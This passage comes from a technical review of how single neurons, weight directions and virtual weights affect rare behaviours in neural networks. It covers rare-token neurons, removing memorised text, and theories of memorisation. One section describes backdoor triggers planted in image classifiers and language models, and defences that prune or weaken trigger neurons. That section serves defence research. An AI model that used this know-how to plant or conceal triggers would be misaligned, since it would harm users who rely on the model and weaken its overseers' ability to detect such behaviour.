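| *Distributed Specialization* | Above the elbow and below the 15th percentile | Pythia and GPT-2, up to 2.8 billion parameters | About 1% of neurons |
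| Liu | Below the 50th percentile | Pythia-410M and GPT-2 XL | 15–20 neurons |

The papers call the top group the plateau, although its influence is not level. Liu and colleagues found that its influence declines at about the same slope as the power law but stays above it. This gap was close to zero early in training and widened gradually. The plateau neurons were more than 0.5 above the power law on the logarithmic scale, which is at least 1.65 times the predicted influence if the logarithms are natural.

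Liu et al. ranked neurons only by their influence on rare tokens. For common tokens, *Distributed Specialization* and Liu et al. report a power law with no plateau. Liu et al. give a steep slope of *κ* = 1.84. If the power law holds up to the top-ranked neuron, the tenth-ranked neuron has only 1.4% of the influence of the first, so common tokens also depend mainly on a few neurons. Rare and common tokens therefore differ in the shape of the curve at the top. Liu et al. also report that 95% of neurons were within 0.1 of the power-law line for common tokens, but this alone cannot rule out a plateau. The other 5% would be 320 of the 6,400 neurons in GPT-2 XL's final layer, many more than the 15–20 that form the plateau for rare tokens.

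### Clustering and attention

*Distributed Specialization* and Liu also investigated whether rare tokens have a separate module, a distinct group of neurons that attention heads supply with information. To look for clusters, they built a network in which each plateau neuron is a node and the links show how closely two neurons' activations are related. They then calculated the network's modularity, which is high when the nodes form groups with strong links within them and weak links between them.

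Liu found modularity of 0.03 to 0.11 for plateau neurons, about the same as for random neurons, but in *Distributed Specialization*, plateau neurons scored 0.27 to 0.39 and random neurons 0.15 to 0.19. That paper concludes that plateau neurons are distributed, because their score was significantly higher than that of random neurons in only one of five models. The support for this conclusion is weak, since all five differences were in the same direction. The two papers measured the links between neurons differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

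Neither result rules out a single module. The networks contained only plateau neurons, so modularity measures whether those neurons split into subgroups, and it would be low if they all activated together as one block. *Distributed Specialization* reports some coordination. Plateau neurons needed fewer independent patterns to account for 95% of the variation in their activations, with 0.72 to 0.81 patterns per neuron, against 0.82 to 0.90 for random neurons. The earlier evidence from Liu and colleagues is less consistent. The average correlation between neurons that promote rare tokens was 0.036 in Pythia-410M, against 0.007 for random neurons, but in GPT-2 Large it was lower than for random neurons.

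The evidence against special routing by attention is more straightforward. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were highly correlated (0.89) and about equally concentrated on a few positions. In Pythia-410M, Liu found that removing the most influential attention head lowered plateau activation by 7.8%, compared with 7.1% for a random head and 42.1% for every head in a layer. So the plateau neurons seem to receive information from many heads. *Distributed Specialization* found a similar pattern in larger models. However, the two papers report identical figures when comparing attention patterns, despite defining rare tokens differently, so that comparison should not count as two independent results.

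### The missing comparison with common tokens

These studies show that some neurons strongly influence rare tokens. The studies would also need to measure those neurons' effect on common tokens, or on average loss, to show that their average effect is small. *Distributed Specialization* ranks neurons separately for common tokens but does not report where the plateau neurons fall in that ranking, so the same neurons could be at the top of both rankings. Liu writes that plateau neurons are "largely inactive" when the model processes common tokens, but gives no measurements of this.

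A neuron can also appear to specialise in rare tokens because models predict those tokens less well. Suppose ablating a neuron lowers the correct token's logit by 0.1 everywhere. The loss rises by about 0.01 nats if the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, and by about 0.1 nats if it gave a probability of 0.01. The neuron has the same effect on the logit in both cases, but its measured effect on the loss is almost ten times as large for the poorly predicted token.

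In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) directly compared tokens of different frequencies, though for components larger than neurons. They looked for circuits, which are sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that carry out a task, in this case copying a token from earlier in a random sequence. They built the sequences from tokens in four frequency bands. Because rare tokens tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, they matched the bands for word length and used only lowercase words. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

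The circuits for different bands contained different connections, but this was weak evidence of specialisation. When the researchers added the connections selected for only one band to a core shared by all bands, accuracy also improved on the other bands. The average improvement there was 81% of the improvement on the original band in the smallest model and 97% in the largest. Only 1–2% of these single-band connections appeared in all three repeated extractions. The 2025 papers do not report whether the same neurons reach the plateau in a second sample of text.

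Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the models process rare and common tokens differently in this task. Their method did detect different mechanisms when tested on small models known to have them. Their main comparison left out the rarest frequency band because it had too few suitable words. They also treated each MLP block as a single unit and did not test for specialised features (patterns of activity that may involve many neurons) inside it. A block involved in processing both rare and common tokens could therefore still contain specialised parts.

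### Direction of the effect

An absolute change in loss is positive whether ablation makes a prediction worse or better. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.2 nats on half the rare tokens and lowers it by 0.2 nats on the other half, its influence is 0.2 nats, even though the model predicts rare tokens equally well on average without it. Likewise, if ablation shifts the loss by random amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, the neuron's influence is about 0.08 nats.

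Liu and colleagues distinguish "boosting" neurons, which make rare tokens more likely, from "suppressing" neurons, which make them less likely. Both kinds can be on the plateau. Ablating a suppressing neuron should generally improve predictions of rare tokens, so any benefit the neuron provides must be elsewhere, perhaps on common tokens.

Probabilities add up to one, so a neuron that changes the total probability of rare tokens must also affect common ones. Suppose rare tokens make up 6% of a text, and the model always gives them a total probability of 6%. Ablating a neuron that boosts rare tokens halves this to 3%. The loss on rare tokens rises by 0.69 nats, while the loss on common tokens falls by 0.031 nats. Weighted by frequency, the average loss rises by only 0.012 nats. This increase is small partly because rare tokens are infrequent, and partly because the improvement on common tokens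 offsets about 70% of the harm.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

The 2025 papers took their ablation method and absolute measure from *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which studied "entropy neurons" in the final layer. Entropy here measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible next tokens. These neurons have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits, because they write in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero.

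Entropy neurons act through the normalisation step. They make the internal state larger, so normalisation divides the whole state by a larger number. This shrinks the differences between logits, which makes the model less confident but mostly leaves the same token in first place. A researcher who checked only the top-ranked token could easily conclude that the neurons did nothing.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this by ablating neurons on 25,600 tokens, both normally and with the normalisation factor held at its original value. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, the effects of the two ablations did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, holding the factor constant removed much of the effect. Changes in the normalisation factor accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma.

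One of the strongest entropy neurons found in GPT-2 Small slightly raises the loss when the model is right and lowers it much more when the model is confidently wrong. These effects can cancel on average. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two possible tokens and the model gives one a probability of 0.99. If an entropy neuron reduces the difference between their logits by a fifth, that probability falls to 0.975. This raises the loss by 0.015 nats if the token is correct and lowers it by 0.90 nats if it is wrong. If the model is wrong in about 1.6% of such cases, the neuron's average effect on the loss is zero.

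Stolfo and colleagues also identified "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One such neuron in Pythia-410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies, because the model otherwise tends to predict common tokens too often. Such a neuron could have a large influence on rare tokens in the later studies, even though it acts on the whole vocabulary. The 2025 papers do not check whether their plateau neurons include token frequency neurons or entropy neurons.

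## Memorised passages and planted triggers

Rare tokens turn up in all kinds of text, so a neuron that affects them may take part in many behaviours. Memorised passages and planted triggers involve much more specific inputs. A language model may recite a passage from its training data only after it receives the opening words, and a network with a planted trigger may misbehave only when the trigger is present. The experimenter knows these behaviours in advance and can decide how often they occur in a test, so a component's conditional effect is easy to measure even when the behaviour is too rare to affect an average.

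### Why memorisation looks flat on average

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that language models use to recite memorised text. They worked mainly with OLMo-2, a family of models whose training data is public. Their components were directions in weight space, each a pattern of changes to many weights at once. They ranked these directions by curvature, which Optimal Brain Damage also uses to estimate a weight's importance.

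Earlier studies had found that the loss on a memorised example is sharply curved, so a small change to the weights can raise it a lot. Merullo and colleagues found that memorisation is instead associated with low curvature when averaged over a dataset, because each passage is sensitive to different directions in the weights. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 2 on every text, while another has a curvature of 5,000 on one passage in 100,000 and zero elsewhere. The second direction has 2,500 times the curvature of the first on that passage, but its average curvature is only 0.05, a fortieth of the first direction's. Averaging dilutes the curvature of such directions. Merullo and colleagues describe them as largely cancelling, but their measure of curvature is a mean of squares, so it is never negative and cannot cancel.

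As with Optimal Brain Damage, the full table of curvatures is too large to calculate. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which needs only two much smaller tables. For each token, let *a* be the activations that enter a weight matrix and *g* the gradient at its output, meaning how fast the loss changes as each output changes. K-FAC averages over many tokens to get

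*A* = mean of *aa*ᵀ and *G* = mean of *gg*ᵀ

The eigenvectors *v*ⱼ of *A* are input directions, and the eigenvalue *μ*ⱼ is the mean squared activation along each one. The eigenvectors *u*ᵢ of *G* are output directions, and *λ*ᵢ measures how sensitive the loss is to changes along each one. Every pair defines a direction in weight space, *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, whose estimated curvature is

*λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ

A direction therefore ranks high if its input part is often strongly active and the loss is sensitive to its output part.

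K-FAC can make rarely active directions look even flatter than the exact average does, because it multiplies two averages where the exact calculation averages a product. If a direction's input and output parts are both active only on the same 1 token in 10,000, its exact average curvature is one ten-thousandth of its curvature on those tokens. K-FAC's estimate is one hundred-millionth, because it divides by 10,000 twice. This helps to place memorisation at the bottom of the ranking, but it would mislead a researcher who used the ranking to decide which directions were safe to ignore.

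*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how sharply the loss of image generators curves as the input changes. This curvature did not reflect how often the models copied individual samples.

### Removing the flat directions

Merullo and colleagues estimated the two tables from about 20 million tokens. They then wrote each weight matrix *W* as a sum of directions:

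*W* = Σ *c*ᵢⱼ *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼᵀ, where *c*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ

They kept the most curved directions, up to 60% of the total curvature, and set the coefficients *c*ᵢⱼ of all the others to zero. This must have removed at least 40% of the directions, because the ones they kept were the most curved. They edited two of the three weight matrices in the MLP blocks of layers 23, 24 and 25.

The ranking does not depend on the size of *c*ᵢⱼ. By the second-order estimate, removing a direction increases the loss by ½*λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ*c*ᵢⱼ², so removing a flat direction with a large coefficient could increase the loss more than removing a steeper one that was kept.

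The main test used passages from the training data that the model could complete word for word, with 64 tokens as the prompt and the next 48 as the target. A second test used historical quotations and required only the last eight tokens. The comparison methods were BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off, and a method that removes directions by singular value, a measure of how strongly a matrix responds to inputs in a given direction. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were as follows.

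| Edit | Training passages recited exactly (%) | Quotations completed exactly (%) | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| Singular values | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |
| K-FAC | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed the kind of passage it had trained on but left most of the quotations intact. The K-FAC edit reduced both without using memorised text to rank the directions, although Merullo and colleagues did use such text to choose which layers to edit. Ranking by singular value worked about as well in this model, so the result doesn't depend on measuring curvature directly. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter model, where it left 27.7% of quotations complete, compared with 39.6% for singular values.

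The K-FAC edit raised perplexity by a fifth, increasing average loss by about 0.18 nats per token. Each direction it removed may have had a very small average effect, but the effect of removing them together was easy to detect on ordinary text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that recitation depends on directions that look flat on average, but it does not show that a model can lose all of them without raising its average loss.

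Exact recitation is also a strict test, because one wrong token in 48 counts as a failure. If errors were independent, a model that got 93% of tokens right would complete only about 3% of passages, so the edited model may have kept much of the text. When Merullo and colleagues changed the position of the prompts, the average exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

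### Effects on arithmetic, facts and reasoning

The edit also changed the model's performance on tasks that do not require recitation.

| Task | Original score (%) | K-FAC edit (%) | BalancedSubnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| University-level mathematics questions (MMLU-Pro) | 23.4 | 15.8 | 22.6 |
| Computer science questions (MMLU-Pro) | 26.1 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
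| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| Trivia with a source text supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Expressions in true-or-false logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

Arithmetic and factual recall suffered most, while logical reasoning and finding answers in a supplied text held up well. General damage to the model cannot explain this pattern, because BalancedSubnet raised perplexity more but harmed arithmetic and recall less. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model gave the same correct working as the original model until the final sum, where it calculated 20 + 80 + 160 as 220.

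Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate with precise machinery that it uses for only a narrow range of inputs. Flat directions could support either mechanism, so the experiment does not distinguish between them.

The results for facts more directly fit the idea that frequency matters. The edit barely affected common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78% in relative terms. The ordering of relations by frequency is only approximate, because it uses a proxy for frequency and comes from an earlier model with different training data.

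The same method improved an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained the classifier with random labels on 10% of its images, which it could fit only by memorising them. After the edit, the classifier gave the memorised label to 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Losing the memorised labels did no harm here because nearly all of them were wrong, but memorising correct labels can be useful.

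### Why accuracy can require memorising rare examples

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner must memorise rare examples to be as accurate as possible on some kinds of data. He counts a label as memorised if a model is much more likely to predict it when the example is in the training set than when it is not. The amount of memorisation is

Pr(correct label, trained with the example) − Pr(correct label, trained without it)

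His model assumes that each class is a mixture of distinct subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. The learner is not given their frequencies, and it cannot label a subpopulation well until it has had a labelled example from it, which then helps it label the other members. The frequencies are long-tailed, so rare subpopulations together make up a substantial share of the data.

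A training set of *n* examples may contain exactly one example from some subpopulation. Memorising it noticeably improves accuracy on new data if the subpopulation's frequency is close to 1 in *n*, but brings almost no benefit if the subpopulation is far rarer, because the learner will hardly ever meet another such example. The learner can't tell from one example which case applies, so its best strategy is to memorise it either way. This argument still holds when some labels may be wrong, as long as the label given to the example is the most likely one.

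In the version without wrong labels, Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + *τ*₁ × expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong

where *τ*₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. If *α* is a subpopulation's frequency and the averages run over all subpopulations,

*τ*₁ = mean of *α*²(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ mean of *α*(1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻¹

For 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, *τ*₁ is about 0.47/*n*. Failing to fit an example that is the only one from its subpopulation therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.001 percentage points, far too little for an ordinary test to detect. But about 17% of the training set, or 8,500 examples, would be such examples. With ten equally common labels, a learner that guessed at all of them would have an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible error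 of about 15%. Feldman suggests that this also explains why compressing a model harms less common groups more, as the pruning studies found.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on ImageNet. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% samples of the training images and, for each image, compared the models trained on it with those that weren't. About 32% of the images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing these images from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is modest, partly because the memorised images include mislabelled ones and outliers that may not help with any test image.

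Individual pairs of images give more direct evidence. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, for which accuracy depended noticeably on a memorised training image of the same class. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had such an effect. In most pairs the two images looked alike, as the theory predicts.

Both papers concern labels, so they do not show that a language model has to recite passages word for word. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes that memorisation may also help a model handle new examples by letting it combine rare features it has memorised.

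### Neurons that are inactive on clean inputs

A planted trigger, or backdoor, gives the experimenter even more control than a memorised passage. An attacker trains a network to give wrong answers when the trigger is present but behave normally on ordinary ("clean") inputs, so its accuracy on clean inputs doesn't reveal the backdoor.

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) reproduced three such attacks to test defences. The triggers were a particular pair of sunglasses for a face recogniser, a noise pattern for a network that recognised spoken digits, and a sticky note for a traffic-sign detector. Some neurons were active when the trigger was present but output zero on clean inputs. Zero ablation of such a neuron has no effect on clean data, however much the trigger's effect depends on it.

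In the first stage of the defence, the defender runs the network on clean inputs, ranks the neurons in its last convolutional layer by average activation, and removes them, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls too far. In the second stage, the defender fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

Pruning went through three phases. The first neurons removed were inactive on every kind of input, and removing them changed nothing. The next were active only with the trigger, so removing them stopped the trigger from working while clean accuracy held up. Trigger success dropped sharply after 68–82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. Pruning then reached neurons used for clean inputs, and accuracy fell. The neurons removed in the first two phases are all inactive on clean data, so only inputs with the trigger can distinguish the two groups. A defender who does not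 know the trigger therefore can't tell when pruning has disabled it.

Pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by 4% reduced trigger success from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Fine-tuning alone was unreliable, because a neuron that is inactive on clean data receives no gradient, so its weights don't change. Combining pruning and fine-tuning worked better.

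| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after both stages (%) | Trigger success with no defence (%) | After fine-tuning only (%) | After both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 97.8, 97.8 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech | 99.0, 98.8 | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Traffic signs | 84.9, 87.3 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

The traffic-sign figures count any misclassification caused by the trigger, which makes that attack easier to carry out and harder to stop. Pruning alone can fail when the trigger relies on neurons also used for ordinary tasks, but adding fine-tuning disabled or weakened such triggers in these tests.

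Pruning can also remove a legitimate rare ability. If the defender's clean data contained no examples of some uncommon traffic sign, a neuron that responded only to that sign would look just like one that responded only to the trigger. Pruning would remove both without lowering accuracy on the clean data.

Researchers still compare newer methods with fine-pruning. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies it to models that process images and text, pruning as many neurons as possible while keeping the score on clean data within 2.5% of the original.

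### Triggers in language models

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six ways of pruning attention heads in BERT, an older language model. They used BERT to classify short texts as positive or negative. The backdoor triggers were a sentence structure in one attack and a literary style in the other. One method removed the heads whose weights had the smallest loss gradients on clean data, then fine-tuned the model.

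With the sentence-structure trigger, the model classified 41.7% of negative texts as positive after fine-tuning alone and 31.7% after this kind of pruning. Clean accuracy stayed near 92%. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate without pruning lowered the error rate almost as much, to 33.4%, and the 1.7-point difference is well within the variation across runs. With the style trigger, the error rate was 28.1% with the best pruning method and 28.2% with the higher learning rate. These results provide little evidence that the triggers depended on heads that were unimportant on clean data. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes on text with unusual wording.

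Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, selected neurons whose average activation differed clearly between inputs with and without a suspected trigger, then weakened them. The neurons did not have to be dormant on ordinary text, as long as the trigger changed their activation enough. The paper reports that, in tests on six language models, weakening about 0.1% of neurons reduced trigger success by more than 95% in relative terms, so a success rate of 60% would fall below 3%. The models kept 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks, on average.

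Chapagain and colleagues also used a different model and different triggers, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Still, Li and colleagues' comparison between inputs measures how a neuron's activity changes when the behaviour occurs, which clean data cannot show. Small groups of neurons may also matter for intended behaviours. Liu, Li and Wu (2026) report in *Perturbation Probing* that such groups influence how language models phrase refusals of harmful requests.

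Even someone who plants a trigger may not know every input that activates it. In two of the models that Li and colleagues examined, shortened versions of the planted phrase often worked too. The behaviour can therefore occur more often than the exact phrase does.

Planted triggers may also be easier to locate than behaviours that a model learns from a few natural examples, because the triggers, though rare in use, were common in the attackers' training data. In the experiments by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, the trigger appeared on 180 of the 1,283 people in the face dataset, and the traffic-sign dataset included a triggered copy of every training image. Training on so many examples strongly favours developing neurons for the trigger, much more than it would for a fact that appears only a few times in a language model's training data.

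## Measuring every connection in a one-layer language model

Someone who knows a trigger or a memorised passage can test a component on that exact text. But nobody has a list of all the rare behaviours of a language model, so researchers who want to explain the whole model have to score its components on general text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic did this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a model small enough that they could score every connection. They wanted to separate the connections that explain the model's behaviour from those that are only noise.

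### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million connections

The model has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP block of 1,024 neurons. It has about 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a context window of 1,024 tokens. Turner and colleagues trained it in a single pass over about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

At each position in a text, the model maintains 256 numbers, called the residual stream. The current token and its position set the starting values. The attention heads and the MLP block then add to them, and the unembedding matrix converts the result into logits. The parts affect each other only through these numbers. Each unit writes to the stream in one direction and reads from it in another. The virtual weight between two units is the dot product of the first unit's writing direction and the second unit's reading direction, and it measures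 the first unit's direct effect on the second. If the virtual weight from the token "IN" to the logit for "E" is 2, this path adds 2 to that logit whenever "IN" is the current token. The measurement is exact because the model has no normalisation step.

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP block with a transcoder, a second network that reproduces the block's output from its input. The transcoder uses 4,096 features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers then calculated every virtual weight between the model's inputs, features and logits. The 5,120 inputs are the 4,096 tokens and the 1,024 positions, and each of the four attention heads has its own set of weights.

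| From | To | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Logits | 20,971,520 |
| Inputs | Features | 20,971,520 |
| Features | Logits | 16,777,216 |
| Inputs, through an attention head | Logits | 83,886,080 |
| Inputs, through an attention head | Features | 83,886,080 |
| Pairs of inputs | Attention scores | 104,857,600 |
| Total | | 331,350,016 |

The transcoder does not reproduce the MLP block perfectly, so Turner and colleagues add the difference back to the logits as a correction. This correction is not part of any virtual weight, so if the transcoder misses some rare computation, the virtual weights' scores cannot reveal it.

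Removing one virtual weight also has no equivalent in the original model, because each of the 2.9 million parameters contributes to many virtual weights. The expanded model can therefore help explain the original but not make it smaller or faster.

### Why some connections are interference

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small trained networks and called it superposition. The overlap creates connections that serve no purpose.

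Suppose a network has to pass three features through two numbers and then recover them. It can give each feature a direction in a plane, at 120 degrees to the other two. The virtual weight from each feature to itself is then 1, as intended, but the virtual weight from each feature to either of the others is −0.5. When only one feature is active, the other two outputs receive −0.5, and a function that turns negative values into zero removes this error. When two features are active, each comes out as 0.5 instead of 1. This error adds little to the average loss if two features rarely occur together.

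The weights of −0.5 are interference weights, which Turner and colleagues define as direct connections between interpretable units that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Their language model must have many, because its 16.8 million virtual weights from tokens to logits (leaving out positions) are all computed from two matrices with 2.1 million parameters in total. Training cannot adjust one of these virtual weights without changing others.

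Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the problem in networks where they knew which connections were intended. One network passed 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active in 2% of inputs. They trained it twice from different random seeds. The intended weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

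Turner and colleagues discuss two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight's actual value and the value it would have without compression. The second, which they adopt, depends on how ablating the weight changes the loss.

Discarding small weights does not always remove interference, because interference weights are not always small. Olah and colleagues built an example with 128 features in 16 dimensions in which intended and interference weights overlap in size. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes the same overlap for one feature of a real language model.

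Olah and colleagues also argue that a method need not find every intended weight, because some are much more important than others. They suggest judging a method by the total loss effect of the weights it keeps. This is sensible if the goal is to reproduce average performance, but a weight that matters on very few inputs will add little to that total.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how far the weight moves the model's output probabilities, whether or not the predictions improve. If *a* is the list of changes the weight makes to the logits at one position, and *p* is the model's probabilities there,

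effectiveness(*w*) = ½ × mean of Varₚ(*a*)

Varₚ is the variance of those changes, with each token counted in proportion to its probability. The formula uses a variance because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result approximates the KL divergence between the outputs with and without the weight, most accurately when the changes are small.

For a weight that leads straight to the logit of one token *j*, the formula becomes

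effectiveness(*w*) = ½*w*² × mean of *s*²*pⱼ*(1 − *pⱼ*)

Here *s* is the activity of the source. For the direct path from a token, it is 1 when that token is present and 0 otherwise. Effectiveness grows with the square of the weight's strength but only linearly with how often the source is active. A weight that adds 2 to a logit on one token in a million has the same effectiveness as a weight that adds 0.002 on every token, if *pⱼ* is the same. The score therefore ranks rare, strong effects higher than a simple average of their sizes would. It is derived from the saliency score in Optimal Brain Damage.

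The mean in this formula does not depend on *w*, so one pass through a text gives it for every weight. Turner and colleagues used about 537 million tokens. For each weight that leads to a feature, they calculated how the feature's activity would change without that weight, which also covers weights that keep a feature switched off. For attention weights, which make up nearly a third of the total, they had to use rougher approximations, such as treating repeated uses of a weight in one text as independent.

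Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is gone, so a positive score means that the weight improves predictions. For a weight that leads to the logit of token *j*, removal lowers that logit by *sw*. The model calculates probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing by the total, and removal multiplies this total by

*r* = 1 − *pⱼ*(1 − *e*⁻ˢʷ)

The loss is the logarithm of the total minus the logit of the correct token. Removal therefore changes the loss by log *r*, and by a further *sw* if *j* is the correct token:

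helpfulness(*w*) = mean of [log *r* + (*sw* if *j* is correct, otherwise 0)]

When *sw* is positive, log *r* is negative. Removing the weight then improves the prediction wherever *j* is wrong and worsens it wherever *j* is right, and helpfulness is the net effect. With the formula, computing this score takes little compute for the three groups of weights that lead to logits. Researchers have to test weights in the other groups individually, so Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness only for samples of those weights.

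### A large connection that only does harm

The word ACETYLCHOLINE, which appears in capitals in the training data, ends in the tokens "IN" and "E". After "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit leads to "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, this weight raises the loss whenever it changes the output.

The harm is small because other paths through the model lower the logit for "utions". Suppose the weight adds 3 to that logit and the model still gives "utions" a probability of only 0.001. Removing the weight would then lower the loss by about 0.00095 nats each time "IN" appears. Turner and colleagues found that the weight was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When they sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, the top two led to "T" and "E", and the rest of the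 top group also led to plausible capitalized endings.

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it is helpful. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text are helpful ones that lead to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters. But another feature is active mainly at the ends of words in European languages, especially French, and its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves these harmful weights down the list, but others remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

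Large weights can also cancel. Another feature is active on line breaks in lists of declarations in program code, and its largest direct inputs come from positions in the text. Positions also affect it through attention, and the two effects almost cancel, leaving a roughly constant value. The direct inputs that matter most come from line breaks and other whitespace. The weight from line breaks is weakly positive, while the weights from other whitespace are strongly negative, so the feature needs much more input from attention to become active on other whitespace than on line breaks.

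Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights to see how it relates to effectiveness across the model, sampling more heavily from the most and least effective weights. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every group of connections, the most effective helpful weight had an effectiveness score at least ten times that of any harmful weight.

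### Removing the least effective connections

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order of effectiveness, starting with the lowest, and measured the average loss on text they had kept out of training. Before they removed any, the loss was 3.38 nats per token.

| Share removed | Virtual weights left | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.00015 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
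| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing 70% of the weights raised perplexity by only about 1%. Ranking the weights by size gave much worse results, with one exception among the negative weights from features to logits. The remaining 99 million weights still outnumber the original model's parameters by about 34 to 1. When Turner and colleagues removed 99% of the weights, leaving about as many as the original model has parameters, performance became much worse.

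The rise of 0.011 nats is a net figure, because the removed weights include harmful ones. The average would also rise by this much if the loss rose by 1 nat on about one token in 93 and did not change on the rest.

Helpfulness gives another estimate of how many weights an explanation would need. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive mean helpfulness and 12.7% had no effect. Most of the others were harmful on average. The 47.6% overstates how many weights are known to be useful, because a weight with no real benefit can score slightly above zero by chance. Still, Turner and colleagues report that tens of percent remain when they count only weights whose helpfulness is statistically distinguishable from zero.

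The most helpful 2.43% of the sampled weights accounted for 90% of the sample's total positive helpfulness, while the most helpful 13.6% accounted for 99%. In the full model, these shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights.

The sample's positive scores add up to 0.000144 nats and its negative scores to 0.0000112. If the sample is representative, the positive scores of all 331 million weights would add up to about 6.1 nats. The last 1% of that total would be about 0.06 nats, spread over about 113 million weights. The totals do not show how many of these weights matter a lot on very few tokens.

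### Effects too small to matter

A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its average effect is hard to measure. Turner and colleagues tested each sampled weight on about a billion tokens and calculated a 95% confidence interval for its mean effect, assuming a normal distribution. They classed a weight as helpful or harmful only if its interval excluded zero.

With so much data, an effect can be statistically significant but negligible. Turner and colleagues therefore also compared each interval with a region of practical equivalence, the range from −*ε* to *ε* within which they would treat an effect as zero. By this test, a weight is helpful if its whole interval lies above *ε*, harmful if it lies below −*ε*, and practically zero if it lies inside the range. Otherwise, the result is uncertain.

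The test needs a value for *ε*, and the candidates were based on the loss budget, which is how much the trained model's weights together reduce the loss. A model that gave all 4,096 tokens equal probability would have a loss of 8.32 nats. The trained model's loss is 3.38, so the budget is 4.94 nats per token. Dividing it equally among the 331 million weights gives about 15 billionths of a nat each. Dividing the budget within each group of connections instead gives between 47 and 290 billionths. The other candidates were fixed fractions of the budget, from one millionth to one ten-thousandth.

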